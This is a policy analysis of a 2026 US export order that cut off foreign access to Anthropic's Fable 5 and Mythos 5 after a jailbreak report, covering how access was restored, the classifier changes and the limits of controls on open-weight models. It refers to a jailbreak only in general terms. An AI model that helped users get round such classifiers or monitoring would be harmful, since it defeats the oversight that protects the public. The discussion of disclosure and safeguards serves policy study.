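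Four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick what evidence the department had used and whether unrestricted models could do the same things (Members of Congress' *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026)). A company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada sued but dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), so that lawsuit produced no ruling on whether the order was lawful.

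### How access returned

On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, but Fable 5 stayed offline. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the permission covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Lutnick could change the list at any time.

The version with fewer safeguards came back first because the government trusted its users. The change also replaced a rule about each person's nationality with one about their employer. Anthropic could apply the employer rule because it already knew which organisations held Mythos accounts. For Fable 5, it would have had to check the citizenship or residence of a very large number of people.

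The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic had promised to look for and address security risks, work with officials on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the restrictions (Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Anthropic also promised to tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks, so researchers who report one to the company can expect officials to hear of it.

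Anthropic brought Fable 5 back with a new, stricter classifier but did not publish figures for the extra false alarms. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, one of the models that had found the same flaws in Anthropic's tests. The change probably denied attackers very little and gave defenders a weaker model for some of their work. Moussouris warned in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that most organisations would never qualify for Mythos and so could not avoid the false alarms.

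### Nationality as a test of trust

Nationality is a poor predictor of who will misuse a model or a jailbreak. The order excluded British hospitals, Canadian programmers and some of the Anthropic researchers best placed to fix the problem. It was not aimed at American criminals, who lost access only because Anthropic shut everything down. A nationality rule makes more sense against a foreign government that can compel its citizens to cooperate, but an order covering every country except the United States is far broader than that threat justifies.

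The order did not keep the jailbreak secret either. It placed no restriction on Amazon's report, which Anthropic showed to Moussouris. Within a day or so, Anthropic and Moussouris both publicly described the technique in general terms to argue that it was harmless. If it had been dangerous, attackers would have learned from the dispute where to look.

Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the episode might also make laboratories reluctant to discuss vulnerabilities with the government (Ma, 2026, *‘It’s not a jailbreak’*). A developer that has seen a competitor lose its main product over a jailbreak report also has a stronger commercial reason to write NDAs that keep finders from warning officials. A law that explicitly protected such warnings would help, as would a published standard for when a report can lead to a shutdown.

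### Open-weight models

None of these measures works well once a model's weights are public. Anthropic could retrain Fable 5's classifier, and it keeps customers' data for 30 days partly to investigate jailbreaks. The developer of an open-weight model can't retrain a classifier or keep data for the copies that other people run. A court could order the developer to stop distributing the model, but thousands of copies might remain, and their owners would not need the developer's permission to keep using them.

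Export law does not solve the problem. Rozenshtein thinks the existing rules fit a model's weights better than its other parts, because weights are something a person can send abroad. The Biden administration added some weights to the control list in January 2025, but the Trump administration abandoned that rule in May. The Biden rule also excluded weights that were already public, as export law generally does with published information. American law can also do little to stop a Chinese developer from publishing its own model.

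Enforcement against closed models therefore helps only until open-weight models can do the same things. In June, Moussouris predicted that many foreign and open-weight models would match Fable and Mythos within months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the best open-weight model about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December. In October, the research group Epoch AI estimated a gap of six to seven months for cybersecurity (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, 2026).

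If the cybersecurity estimate is right and the gap stays the same, open-weight models will match the hacking abilities of June's closed models around the turn of the year. The estimates rest largely on benchmark scores, so a particular dangerous skill could arrive earlier or later. Abilities in biology may follow a different timetable if developers leave dangerous data out of training. But if a secrecy agreement still binds the finder of a hacking jailbreak after two years, it will probably have lost most of its value, because attackers will be able to get similar help from a model that nobody can monitor or switch off.
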